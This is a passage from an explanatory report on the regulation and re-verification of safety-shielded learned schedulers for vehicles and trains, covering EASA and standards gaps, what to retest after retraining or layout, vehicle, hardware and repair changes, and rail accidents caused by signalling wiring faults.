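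Much of this is not yet binding. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning but leave reinforcement learning, the method behind most learned schedulers, for a later extension (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA was still moving towards those specific requirements in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

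The industry standard has the same gap. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on guidelines for aircraft systems that use machine learning, gave June 2026 as the standard's target publication date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning had a target date of 30 June 2027.

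The 2024 functional safety report ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI-controlled equipment that a conventional safety function protects. A learned dispatcher whose requests are checked by a railway interlocking belongs to the second group, so the evidence about it mainly concerns delays, deadlock and how often the interlocking rejects its requests.

### What to repeat after a change

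| Change | External shield | Proof about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Still valid if the shield, its inputs and its timing stay the same | Repeat the proof |
| New map or layout | Update the conflict table and recompute the shield | Repeat it for the new layout |
| New vehicle type | Add its size, braking and acceleration, then recompute | Repeat it with the new vehicle's motion |
| New computer or software library | Test its outputs and timing again | Repeat it unless it already covers the new rounding |
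| Repair to sensors, radio or wiring | Test every function that uses the repaired part | Test the network's inputs again |

An external shield's proof covers any policy, so it still holds after the scheduler is retrained. However, a larger network on the same computer could slow the shield down, so engineers need to repeat the timing tests. They also need to measure interventions and deadlocks again, since the shield doesn't control how well the new policy schedules.

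A shield that runs only in some states needs more care when the network is retrained. Corsi and colleagues switch their shield off wherever a verifier has proved the network safe. Retraining invalidates those proofs, so the operator has to run the shield everywhere until the verifier has finished checking the new network.

A map change is risky while robots are moving. If one robot has the old map and another has the new one, each may follow its own conflict table and still enter the same space. The operator can stop traffic until every robot confirms the new version, or keep the affected area closed in both versions during the change.

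For a new vehicle type, the designer has to choose which limits to use. At 14 m/s, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 14 m, while a loaded van that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 19.6 m. Using the van's limits for every vehicle is simple but reduces capacity, while separate limits save space but make the guarantee depend on identifying each vehicle correctly. The designer also has to account for maintenance vehicles. After MTR introduced new signalling on the Tsuen Wan Line, several other lines kept the old system, so maintenance trains that work across lines have to switch between the two, according to The Standard's *MTR tweaks late night Tsuen Wan Line trains after new signal system*.

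Repairs can introduce faults into a protective layer that worked before. In August 2017, a passenger train leaving London Waterloo hit a stationary engineering train at 21 km/h because a set of points was in the wrong position. *Report 19/2018* (2018) traces this to uncontrolled wiring added to get around a problem while testing changes to the signalling. In RAIB's *Two trains in the same signal section at South Wingfield, Derbyshire* (2023), the chief inspector compared that October 2022 incident with Waterloo and two other accidents. In each case, work on the signalling had introduced a wiring fault that later testing missed.

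After a separate incident in Wellington, the Transport Accident Investigation Commission of New Zealand advised operators to test safety-critical systems fully after any change and to train the people who use them. For a shielded scheduler, the tests should include the conflicts that the shield blocked before the change. Engineers should also record every temporary connection and disabled check, and confirm that the connections have been removed and the checks re-enabled before vehicles move again.
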